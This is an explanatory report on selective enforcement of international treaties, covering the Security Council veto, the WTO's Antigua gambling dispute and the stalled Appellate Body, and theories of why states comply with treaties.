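# How selective enforcement affects participation and compliance in international treaties

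## What treaty enforcement is and when it is selective

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. States use treaties to limit weapons, lower tariffs, protect the ozone layer and prosecute war crimes, and governments have long complained that these rules are enforced against some violators but not others. Enforcement means any response to a violation that leaves the violator worse off, from a formal finding to sanctions, prosecution or the loss of benefits. It is selective when relevantly similar violations meet different responses for reasons that the treaty does not recognise. Selective enforcement may affect participation, meaning whether a state joins a treaty, stays in it and takes part in its bodies. It may also affect compliance, meaning whether a state does what the treaty requires, for whatever reason. Scholars disagree about how large either effect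 is.

### How a state becomes bound

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules. Negotiators first agree on a text, and a representative of each willing state signs it. Signature alone binds a state under some treaties, but others also require the state to ratify, which means formally declaring to the other states that it consents to be bound. Between signature and ratification, a state has only a modest duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of select depositary terms*. Once a state has consented and the treaty is in force for it, the state is a party.

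A state can consent to only part of a treaty by making a reservation, a statement on joining that excludes or modifies certain provisions for itself. Reservations are reciprocal, so if a state opts out of a clause that lets parties sue one another, the clause does not apply between that state and any other party. Some treaties forbid reservations, and no state may make one that is incompatible with the treaty's purpose.

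A party can leave a treaty on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party is presumed to have no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state leaving under either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. Leaving ends a state's future duties under the treaty but does not cancel obligations that arose earlier. A state that never joined has no obligations under the treaty, though some of the same rules may bind it as customary law, which is practice that states accept as binding without a written treaty.

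### Who can respond to a violation

No world government enforces treaties, so other states respond to violations alone, together or through bodies they have set up. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets default rules for responding to a material breach, which it defines as an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties may, by unanimous agreement, suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or among all parties. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If one state's breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament might under a disarmament treaty, any other party may suspend its own performance.

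These remedies allow the other parties to stop performing their own obligations. That is a real threat in a trade or arms agreement, because each side values the other's restraint. It does little to enforce a human rights treaty, since a government that tortures its prisoners loses nothing when its neighbours start torturing theirs. The convention also rules out this response for provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people.

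Many treaties therefore set up their own inspectors, complaint panels or courts, but a ruling does not automatically lead to a penalty. The Policy Center for the New South's *The International Justice System* (2025) notes that the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, relies on states' consent and on the UN Security Council to enforce its judgments, which often weakens its impact. Edgardo Sobenes gave an example at an American Society of International Law panel. In November 1984 the court held that it had jurisdiction over Nicaragua's complaint about American military and paramilitary activities, and the United States announced that it would take no further part in the case.

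*Double Standards in UN Political Bodies* (2025), by Steven Ratner, who counts himself among the sceptics of international courts, describes a trade-off in choosing who should enforce treaties. Judges and expert committees are more likely than political bodies made up of states to treat like cases alike, but they cannot enforce their rulings, and their decisions carry less weight with the target. Drawing on Rosalyn Higgins, Ratner adds that most powers of international organisations are authorisations, not duties. The Vienna rules on breach likewise entitle parties to respond but do not oblige them to. Much uneven enforcement is therefore lawful, so a definition of selective enforcement has to identify the unevenness that goes beyond the discretion the rules were written to allow.

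### The definition and four hard cases

Patryk Labuda, on the same panel, divided any charge of double standards into two questions, whether similar situations are being treated differently and, if so, whether there is a valid justification. These questions are easier to apply if the justification has to come from the treaty. Enforcement is then selective when the same obligation binds two states, their violations are alike in the respects that matter under the treaty (above all gravity), and the responses differ because of something the treaty doesn't treat as relevant, such as an alliance or a trade deal.

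Governments seldom announce reasons of that kind, so in practice an analyst has to rule out the legitimate explanations and see what difference is left. Critics often mistake four of these explanations for selective enforcement.

Some treaties openly assign different duties to different states. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, for example, has two classes of member. In climate law, developing countries accept lighter obligations under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Hansong Li, another of the panellists, described exemptions of this sort as a remedial kind of double standard. They are not selective enforcement, because a state that meets its lighter target has not violated the treaty. A critic may still think the bargain unfair, but that is an objection to the treaty's text. Enforcement would be selective if the treaty's bodies let a developing country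 miss the target it had accepted but pursued another country that had missed the same target by the same amount.

A lack of jurisdiction can be mistaken for selective enforcement. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes and other mass atrocities, and critics have accused its prosecutor of putting justice for Ukrainians ahead of justice for Syrians. Labuda thought this criticism might be misplaced, because the court had no jurisdiction over Syria at the time. But the Security Council can refer a situation to the court even when the state concerned is not a party to its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. Andreas Schüller's *Some Reflections on Recent Developments on Double Standards and Selectivity* (2025) recounts that this power was included in the treaty after heavy lobbying by powerful states. Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014. The charge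 of selectivity therefore fails against the prosecutor, who could not open a case, but remains open against the Council. This is a good reason to identify who is responsible for enforcement before judging whether it is selective.

Scarcity is another reason why enforcers take only some cases. Schüller points out that all criminal law is selective, and that the two most important practical limits are missing evidence and the failure to catch suspects. Ratner would let a political body weigh its capacity for follow-up and its prospects of success. In 2021 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of elected member states, created a commission to investigate atrocities in Ethiopia, on which Ratner served. The vote was 21 to 15 with 11 abstentions, and the renewal in 2022 passed by only 21 to 19 with 7 abstentions. Ethiopia refused entry to the investigators, who interviewed witnesses remotely or outside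 the country. In 2023 the Council let the inquiry lapse and dropped Ethiopia from its agenda, although by Ratner's account violations continued and the war had caused more casualties than any other in the period. He attributes this to Ethiopian diplomacy and to the wish of the European Union and others for better relations, but he has an interest in the matter, and the motives are his interpretation. Scarcity explains why a body takes few cases, but it does not easily explain why the Council dropped the gravest one, so on the facts as Ratner gives them this was selective enforcement.

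Lawful discretion is the hardest of the four to separate out. Under the Rome Statute, a case is inadmissible if a state with jurisdiction is itself investigating or prosecuting, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. The ICC closed its preliminary examination of abuse by British forces in Iraq because of British proceedings, although it had concerns about aspects of them. Schüller, whose organisation had filed submissions in the matter, sees a habit of giving Western democracies the benefit of the doubt. Yet the treaty allows deference to genuine domestic proceedings, so the closure alone does not show selective enforcement. It would be selective if the court had accepted from Britain a record that it rejected, or would reject, from another state. Schüller asserts such a pattern but does not compare the proceedings, so the question remains open.

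Germany later went further, arguing in the court's Palestine proceedings that a state committed to the rule of law, with a robust and independent legal system, should get more time to prosecute its own people. Independent courts are relevant to whether an investigation is genuine, but a presumption in favour of a whole class of states would settle that question before anyone had looked at the investigation.

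### Assessing a charge of double standards

These tests need evidence about particular violations, but diplomats usually hear a speech and have to decide whether it deserves an answer. Dustin Lewis's *International Law and State Allegations of Double Standards* (2025) offers a framework for that decision, based on more than 900 statements that states made in the UN General Assembly between 2000 and late 2024. Its working definition of these allegations is broader than selective enforcement and covers any claim of unprincipled unequal treatment in how states develop, interpret, justify or enforce international law.

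Lewis sorts the claims by what the speaker is doing and by where the legal effect would fall. The speaker may be reproaching others for failing a principle, diagnosing a fault in a practice, blaming the structure of the system, or alleging that someone is using the law as a tool. The effect could be on doctrine, procedure, the structure of institutions or their legitimacy. Indonesia was diagnosing a practice in 2011 when it complained that states selectively applied universal jurisdiction, the principle that lets national courts try grave crimes committed abroad. Cuba was blaming the structure of the system in 2000 when it demanded an end to the "undemocratic veto privilege" in the Security Council. Better enforcement could not resolve Cuba's complaint, because the unequal rights are written into the UN Charter.

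A government deciding whether to engage with a claim of selective enforcement can ask four questions. Is the claim about a specific norm or institution? Does it have a stated or implied normative basis? Is it a criticism of interpretation, implementation or institutional design? Is its purpose to reaffirm legal principles or to press for change?

Cuba and Iran appealed to non-selectivity when they opposed renewing the Ethiopia inquiry. Ratner reports that for them, avoiding double standards meant having no country-specific investigations under the relevant agenda item. Their claim does well on all four questions because it had a definite target, a stated principle, a criticism of institutional design and a proposed reform. It is weak on substance, since inaction everywhere treats grave and minor violations alike, and Ratner observes that the same states did not seem to object to the separate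 agenda item on Palestine. These weaknesses do not count against Lewis's framework, because he says outright that he does not judge whether any allegation is true or sincere. The framework identifies charges that call for a reply, and whether that reply should be an admission depends on the cases.

### Why counting cases is not enough

The evidence for selectivity is usually a count of cases, but that count needs to be compared with the number of situations that qualified for a case. In an invented example, 60 situations qualify, 45 in region A and 15 in region B, and a treaty body opens nine cases against states in A and one against a state in B. It has acted on 20% of the qualifying situations in A and 6.7% of those in B, so the disparity is 3 to 1, not the 9 to 1 ratio of the case counts.

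Even that figure is unreliable. If the body had picked its ten cases at random from the 60, seven or eight would be expected to come from A, and nine or more would come from A about 22% of the time. If just one of the ten had come from B instead of A, the rates would be 17.8% and 13.3%, a ratio of only 1.3 to 1. A tally of so few cases can neither establish bias nor rule it out, so the reasons given in individual decisions are better evidence.

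The enforcement rate also depends on which situations are counted in the denominator. If only 18 of the situations in A and 2 of those in B were truly grave, and all ten cases came from among them, the rate is 50% in both regions. A fair count of qualifying situations leaves out non-parties, states with lighter duties, minor violations and matters that domestic courts have genuinely handled. But an analyst who takes these exclusions from the enforcer's own decisions risks hiding the bias they are trying to detect. The list of violations has to come from another source, because if the enforcer calls violations by its friends "insufficiently grave", they drop out of the denominator and the rates look even.

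### Actual and perceived selectivity

King Abdullah of Jordan told the UN General Assembly that trust in the UN's ideals was crumbling because of a broad belief that "some nations are above international law". Hughes and Labuda (2025), in *International Law and Double Standards*, quote the speech to show how far such perceptions have spread. They also note that the same accusation can be a call for consistency or a way to deflect criticism. In a panel discussion, Labuda warned against taking every comparison at face value, and asked whether Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the 2011 intervention in Libya, which the Security Council had authorised, were the same kind of violation.

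States' public statements are weak evidence even of what they believe. India has repeatedly called the ICC a "Western tool", which a contributor to Verfassungsblog cites as an example of states using the critique of bias for their own ends, partly to evade accountability. Crisis Group says historians of the UN do not take quarrels over double standards too seriously, and cites Thomas Franck's 1984 judgement that members spoke and voted according to their perceived political self-interest. This does not show that a belief that enforcement is biased is harmless when a government sincerely holds it.

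Actual and perceived selectivity need separate measures. Measuring actual selectivity requires comparing an independent list of violations with a record of responses. Measuring perceived selectivity requires surveys and private records where they exist, and otherwise evidence of actions that involve a sacrifice, such as giving up a benefit or leaving a treaty. States may act on either kind of selectivity. In the invented example, a government in region A that has heard only "nine cases out of ten" may leave a treaty because of a 9 to 1 bias that does not exist. A government in region B may have noticed, correctly, that its own penalty chance (the probability that a violation by it is actually penalized) is low, and may therefore violate more freely. A study that recorded only complaints would detect the government in A but miss the one in B, which has no reason to complain.

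## How enforcement becomes uneven, step by step

Punishing a state for violating a treaty takes five steps. Someone has to detect the violation, and a government or an official has to complain about it. A court, panel or council then has to find that the state broke the rule, some body has to decide on a penalty, and other states have to carry it out. Failure at any step ends the case without a penalty, so a state can expect to escape punishment if it has protection at just one of them.

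### The five steps

Violations come to light through inspections, intelligence, journalism and the violator's own reports. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, reports that treaty-makers have increasingly provided for fact-finding since the Second World War, with the Biological Weapons Convention a significant exception. When a treaty has no inspectors, governments with good intelligence do most of the detecting. Such a government can gain by exposing a rival, but if it exposes an ally it loses goodwill and may reveal its sources. It can prevent a case against an ally by withholding what it knows.

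A state that complains about a treaty violation spends money and may also lose aid, market access or diplomatic support. It benefits only if the violation hurt it in particular, and complaints are rare where no state has such a stake. Yang (2006), in *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good*, found that parties to the convention on trade in endangered species had never used its formal adjudication in 30 years, despite several significant violations. A state that sells much of its output to the violator may decide not to complain, and that decision leaves no public record.

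The formal finding may come from judges, independent experts or a council of governments. Judges and experts risk little personally by ruling against a powerful state. Governments on a council have more to lose, since their allies, lenders and customers can see how they vote. The IAEA's Board of Governors, which referred Iran to the Security Council, is a council of this kind. A powerful state that cannot sway the judges may still be able to block their appointment, as the United States has done at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

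After a finding of violation, governments usually have to decide whether to penalise the violator, although a few environmental treaties have automatic penalties. Each government weighs the value of upholding the rule against its relations with the violator. An ally of the violator can end the case at this point if it has a veto, and can otherwise bargain for a delay or a weaker penalty.

Governments then have to carry out the penalty through their own customs officers, banks and courts. Exporters in the sanctioning states lose sales, and the violator's largest trading partner bears most of that loss. That partner's participation also matters most, because the violator can reroute trade through any large economy that doesn't join the sanctions.

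### Why states leave punishment to others

At each step, the state that acts bears the burden of enforcement, but all the others benefit. Yang therefore describes treaty enforcement as a public good, meaning a good that nobody can stop others from enjoying once it exists. If one state penalises a country for making banned ozone-depleting chemicals, the ozone layer recovers for everyone, including states outside the treaty. Each state would therefore prefer another to do the punishing. National governments avoid this problem by funding police and courts with public money, but states have no comparable shared fund for enforcing treaties.

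Some invented figures show how this leads to selective enforcement. Suppose that punishing a violation costs the punisher $10 million and is worth $100 million in total to a treaty's 50 parties, or $2 million each. The parties would benefit as a group, but any one of them acting alone would lose $8 million. Now suppose that one large economy receives $15 million of the benefit. It would gain $5 million by acting alone, so it punishes the violator and the other 49 parties pay nothing. Suppose the next violator does the same harm but is an ally, and punishing it would cost the large economy another $6 million by damaging their relationship. The large economy would then lose $1 million by acting, so the second violation goes unpunished.

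Power also affects which responses a state can use. A state may lawfully do something unfriendly, such as cutting discretionary aid, but Yang considers this a weak sanction in most multilateral settings. Breaching the treaty in return fails for common goods, as it does for human rights, because polluting in reply to pollution adds to the damage. Expulsion is a serious threat in the WTO, where membership is valuable, but expelling a polluter from an environmental treaty would release it from its duties. Reprisals, acts that would be unlawful if the other side had not broken the treaty first, can hurt much more. In practice, only powerful states can use them effectively, because the target may retaliate. Overall, Yang judged in 2006 that the vast majority of treaty violations went unanswered.

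### How small differences multiply

The chance of a penalty is the product of the chances at each step, given that the case has passed the earlier steps. The table uses invented figures for an ordinary state and for one with powerful friends. It combines deciding on a penalty and carrying it out into a single step.

| Step | Ordinary state | Protected state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
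| Complaint | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Formal finding | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Penalty decided and executed | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 |
| Penalty chance | 16.8% | 0.6% | 28 |

The ordinary state is 28 times as likely to be penalized as the protected state. Most of the gap comes from the last step, but the smaller differences at the complaint and the finding more than double it. If friends protected the state only at those two steps, its penalty chance would be 7.2%, still less than half of the ordinary state's. Several small differences can also produce a large gap without any single large one. If a state's cases are 20% less likely than other cases to get through each of five steps, its penalty chance is only a third of the normal one.

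Better detection alone would not make enforcement more even. With perfect detection, the two chances of a penalty rise to 21% and 0.75%. The first is still 28 times the second, and the gap between them grows from about 16 percentage points to about 20.

The steps also affect one another. A government that expects an ally of the violator to block any penalty has little reason to complain, so the 0.3 for complaints in the table may result from the 0.05 for penalties. An analyst who looked only at complaints would mistake a problem with the voting rules for timidity among governments.

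### The Security Council veto

The UN Security Council has the strongest powers of any international enforcer, since it can impose sanctions and authorise force. Five of its fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A resolution fails if any of them votes against it, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains. The General Assembly debates vetoes afterwards but cannot overturn them. According to Yang, before 1990 the Council authorised force only once, in Korea, and economic sanctions only twice, against Rhodesia and South Africa. It used these powers just over a dozen times in the next decade and a half.

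*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to April 2026, which blocked 265 proposals. Russia, including the Soviet Union, cast 156 of them, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 22 and France 18. These totals exaggerate Russia's lead in blocking enforcement, because 51 of the Soviet vetoes kept applicants out of the UN. Russia cast 105 vetoes on peace and security, and the United States cast 87.

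The United States cast its first veto in 1970, when it joined Britain in blocking a resolution that would have condemned Britain for not using force to overthrow Rhodesia's white-minority government. Since then it has used the veto far more than any other permanent member, most often on decisions it considers harmful to Israel, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods*. An older count by TRT World found 49 American vetoes on resolutions related to Israel, which is still more than half of all American vetoes. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *How the US has used its power in the UN to support* counts 21 vetoes in support of Israel from 1982 to 1990 alone, on resolutions that criticised Israel's conduct in Lebanon and the occupied Palestinian territories.

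A single permanent member can veto a draft resolution even if every other Security Council member supports it. In June and September 2025, the United States vetoed drafts on Gaza that the other 14 members supported, according to *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments cast in formal Security Council* (2025). Permanent members can also use the veto to protect themselves. In February 2025, Russia vetoed two amendments to a resolution on Ukraine, which it had invaded.

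A count of vetoes is only a rough measure of blocked penalties. Several of the vetoed Gaza drafts called for a ceasefire, which would not in itself have punished anyone, so counting every veto overstates how many penalties were blocked. The count also leaves out drafts that nobody put to a vote because the outcome was obvious, and nobody knows how many there were.

The veto can also affect detection and execution. UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in September 2025, together with authority for a panel of experts to monitor them, but Council members never approved the experts whom the Secretary-General proposed (Business Standard, *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*). In September 2026 the United States proposed extending the panel's mandate for a year. Russia and China vetoed the proposal, which received 11 votes in favour and two abstentions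 (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*).

The American delegate said that the panel's experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. Russia argued that the return of the sanctions was illegal and that the panel therefore had no legal basis. Neither country was neutral, since the United States was at war with Iran and accused Russia and China of hiding their own dealings. Whoever is right about the law, the sanctions remain in force without a UN panel to report who is breaking them. A Russian veto in March 2024 also left the sanctions on North Korea without a UN panel, and Western governments later took part in a separate monitoring team. A similar team for Iran could help detect some violations, but the evidence would come from Iran's opponents.

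### Who brings complaints at the WTO

Under the WTO's dispute rules, no single member can veto the middle steps of enforcement. A member that thinks another has broken the trade rules first asks for consultations and then for a panel of adjudicators. The accused can block the first request for a panel but not the second. Members then adopt the panel's report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, so the loser and its allies cannot block the report. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) calls this the negative consensus rule. An appeal interrupts this process, and the winner has to carry out any retaliation itself.

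Large economies bring a large share of WTO complaints. The WTO's legal affairs director put the totals at 124 for the United States and 114 for the European Union, followed by Brazil, India and Mexico (Mail & Guardian, *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, 2026). The WTO numbers its disputes in order and had reached 646 by November 2026, so the United States and the European Union brought about 37% of them.

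Their targets are often large as well. In February 2026, disputes before the members included Chinese complaints against the United States and India, a European complaint against China, and an Indonesian complaint against the European Union (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). In November, they included a Chinese complaint against Türkiye and a Brazilian complaint against the United States (WTO, 2026, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*).

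Large exporters sell more goods in more markets and so encounter more violations, so the fact that they file more complaints does not prove that small states are afraid to complain. The cost of a case is a more direct sign of unequal access. Antigua and Barbuda said it had spent much more than $2 million to bring one dispute and seek redress, a trivial sum for the United States but a considerable one for a small island state. WTO members evidently see a problem, since they held a session in November 2026 on access for developing and least-developed countries.

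### Antigua's gambling case

Antigua and Barbuda had 93 licensed gambling organisations in 2001, which employed 1,900 people, and online gambling was its second-largest employer after tourism, according to *The Antigua-United States*, a study of its trade dispute with the United States on the US International Trade Commission's website. In March 2003 Antigua complained that American laws against remote gambling broke a promise made under the WTO's agreement on services to open that market.

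USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* records that the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal, upheld the core of Antigua and Barbuda's claim in April 2005, and that a further panel found in March 2007 that the United States had failed to comply. The United States lost on narrow grounds. The Appellate Body accepted that the US laws were necessary to protect public morals, but the United States had not shown that it applied them without discrimination, because another federal statute appeared to permit remote betting on horse races.

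Antigua could now retaliate by suspending some of its own obligations towards the United States. Barriers against American services would have hurt Antigua while barely affecting the American economy, so it asked to suspend protection of American intellectual property, such as films and software. Antigua claimed $3.443 billion, while the United States put the damage at $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrators allowed the suspension but capped it at $21 million a year. Simon Lester explains in ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* that the majority assumed the United States would have complied by opening only horse-race betting. One arbitrator dissented, arguing that the whole remote gambling market should count.

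The United States had meanwhile begun withdrawing its original promise on gambling. The services agreement permits this if the withdrawing state negotiates compensation with affected members. Eight members asked for compensation, and the United States settled with several of them but not with Antigua. USTR argued that completing the withdrawal would make the dispute moot.

In January 2013 the WTO formally authorised Antigua to retaliate. The United States called the plan "theft" and said it had never meant to include gambling in its commitments. It also warned that retaliation would hurt the chances of a settlement and discourage foreign investment in Antigua (New, 2013, *WTO: Antigua To Retaliate Against US By Suspending IP Rights Protection*). The authorisation gave Antigua some leverage. Antigua's lawyer told infojustice that he had heard more from American negotiators in two weeks than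 in the previous ten years.

Yet Antigua had not retaliated by 2017. Its ambassador, Sir Ronald Sanders, told the WTO that year that his country had too high a regard for American owners of intellectual property. *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO* (New, 2017) also quotes him calling the United States Antigua's "largest and richest neighbour". Dependence on the United States probably mattered more than regard, since tourism generated over half of Antigua's income and a third of its tourists were American. Retaliation would also have been awkward to administer, because Antigua might have had to confine the copying to its own market, use only works of wholly American origin and prove that it stayed under the cap.

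Sanders said that Antigua's losses had passed $200 million by 2017 and that the American offer was about $2 million. A year later he put the losses at $315 million, which equals fifteen years of the award, so his two totals must count from different dates. American officials replied that they had made repeated offers, that Antigua's demands were extreme and that the rules did not provide for monetary payments. In January 2025 Antigua had still received nothing. Jamaica Observer (2025) reports that the prime minister's chief of staff expected a settlement to take almost another generation, while Antigua continued to "massage" its relationship with its most important trading partner.

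Sanders contrasted this with Brazil, which won a similar right to suspend American intellectual property and then received more than $440 million in settlements in 2010 and 2014. Brazil's case concerned cotton subsidies and the two awards were not equal, so the contrast cannot isolate the effect of size. It still fits how the remedy works, because the WTO gave both winners permission to retaliate, which is useful only to the extent that the winner can hurt the loser.

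### The empty Appellate Body

Appointing a member of the Appellate Body requires consensus, so one state can prevent it. RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* reports that the United States has blocked new appointments since 2017, after rulings that it says exceeded the body's mandate, including some on its cotton subsidies and export credit guarantees. Serving members' terms ran out, and the body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. The first Trump administration began blocking appointments and, according to Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, the Biden administration did not reverse the policy.

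A member that loses before a panel can still appeal, but nobody can hear the appeal, so the report never takes effect and the winner cannot obtain permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void". It gives the loser back much of the veto that the negative consensus rule had taken away. Lester wrote in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that most panel reports had been appealed this way, and the WTO's legal affairs director counted 25 such appeals by September 2026.

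The American complaint about the WTO's Appellate Body deserves an answer on its merits, since states did not agree to let judges create new obligations for them. The United States has listed 56 examples of what it regards as overreach between 2000 and 2019. But blocking appointments also protects it from adverse rulings unrelated to those examples. In February 2026 it blocked a proposal by 130 members to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies. At the same meeting it appealed to the empty body against a panel ruling for China on tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act. By November 2026 the proposal had the support of 132 members, and the United States rejected it for the 102nd time.

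Other members also appeal into the void. The European Union and Indonesia both appealed a ruling on steel duties in November 2025, although the European Union said it had repeatedly asked Indonesia to accept arbitration instead. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the system is not functioning, and The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) cites 55 new cases since the paralysis began. That is about eight a year, compared with about 31 a year in the WTO's first eight years, when members filed more than 250. Some governments may have stopped filing complaints because they expect an appeal into the void, but the figures alone do not rule out other causes, such as fewer disputes worth litigating.

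Some members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its participants agree to send appeals between them to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. Cambodia's entry in 2026 brought it to 62 WTO members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. China, Japan, Brazil and the European Union take part, but the United States does not. If Japan breaks a trade rule at Brazil's expense, Brazil can therefore get a binding ruling. If the United States commits the same violation, it can block a binding ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

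The United States can still punish others without going through the WTO. In 2026 it imposed extra duties of 25% and 12.5% on Brazilian products after investigations under its own trade law. Brazil asked for a WTO panel on 24 November, and the United States objected. A second request would produce a panel automatically, but if Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to the WTO's appeals court, which has no judges.

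## What theories of compliance predict when enforcement is unequal

A state that can veto sanctions or block trade rulings is unlikely to be penalized for violating some treaties. Whether it violates them, and how the other parties respond, depends on why states comply with treaties. Lawyers and political scientists have pointed to habit, fear of punishment, reputation, respect for fair rules and pressure from domestic courts. Most of them were writing about enforcement in general, so their positions on unequal enforcement mostly have to be inferred.

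### Violations that nobody chose

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their treaties. Governments lack the staff and time to recalculate the net benefit of every commitment, so officials follow the rule by default. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and officials feel some obligation to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove this assumption, or the rival one that states break treaties whenever doing so benefits them. They ask, for example, how anyone would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

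If states tend to comply, most violations need an explanation other than greed. One is that treaty language is often ambiguous. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, prohibited import quotas, so the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their own exports "voluntarily". Whether that broke the agreement is debatable. Another explanation is that some states can't do what they promised. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, and most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help. A third is that big economic changes take years, so an early check will find violations that are only delays.

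For violations of this kind, the chance of a penalty hardly matters. A ministry that cannot track its country's chlorofluorocarbons will miss the deadline whether that chance is 5% or 60%. Punishing that country more harshly than a richer one would be unfair but would not change the result. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and persistent pressure on governments to explain themselves. They distrust sanctions partly because sanctions are selective. Only major powers can impose them alone, and they work best against weak states.

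Chayes and Chayes accept that some violations are deliberate. A 1972 US-Soviet treaty on missile defences required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards. The Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. The United States complained for years and linked the matter to future arms agreements, but it never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

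Chayes and Chayes conclude that most parties will keep complying even when others commit many violations, but that a treaty might collapse once violations pass some level, or after an especially serious one by a major player. In 1989 the parties to the convention on endangered species banned the ivory trade, and Japan, a major importer, could lawfully have exempted itself. The United States and several European countries pressed it to accept the ban, because little of the ban would have been left without Japan. On this view, enforcers should concentrate on the states whose violations could bring the treaty down, which are often the states best protected from enforcement.

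### Shallow treaties and deep ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that compliance is generally high despite little enforcement, but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They imagine a school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because her district's orchestras, after losing 75% of theirs, play no more wrong notes at concerts than a rival district's. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. States similarly choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect the parties to break.

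A treaty's difficulty here means its depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives an extreme example of a shallow rule. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total catches at roughly what the industry wanted. Compliance looked almost perfect, although evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures, and the whale population still crashed. Raustiala also notes that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires many states simply to continue not building nuclear weapons. A high compliance rate among them is weak evidence of whether the few tempted states feel deterred.

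To show why deeper treaties need punishment, Downs and colleagues model two states that both gain from lower tariffs. Each would gain still more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts, which makes this a prisoners' dilemma. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their numerical example, both tariffs start at 100%. A treaty that cuts them by 5% holds if the victim of cheating suspends cooperation for two periods, but even permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. A punishment works in this model if the violator loses at least as much from it as it gained by cheating. The punishment does not have to be fair or match the harm done to the victim.

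In this theory, a state complies when its expected penalty exceeds its gain from violating, so unequal enforcement does no damage in itself. A protected state may comply with a shallow treaty because it has little to gain by violating it, but it will violate a deep one. Negotiators who anticipate this may settle for a shallower text. Selective enforcement would then never appear as a violation, because the protected state would be complying with a rule that the others had already weakened for its sake.

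The available evidence fits the theory without proving it. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reports a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of multilateral environmental agreements. But states that wanted a deep treaty may also have wanted strong enforcement, and enforcement provisions may be applied unevenly or not at all. As trade agreements became more demanding, governments replaced GATT's dispute procedure, which a losing party could block, with the WTO's automatic one. The empty Appellate Body has partly undone that change, so the theory predicts more violations of the most burdensome trade rules.

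Deliberate cheating is harder to explain with a theory that attributes noncompliance to ambiguity and incapacity. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and Downs and colleagues cite research finding that Japan broke its rules systematically and often in secret. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced. Vague terms caused some of the treaty's problems, but they do not explain why a government would misstate a ship's size.

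Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence for their view. Early treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where nobody could check, and captains widely ignored them. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes stress that inspectors could easily see the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. The new rule raised both the chance of detection and the penalty, so the case can't show which one increased compliance.

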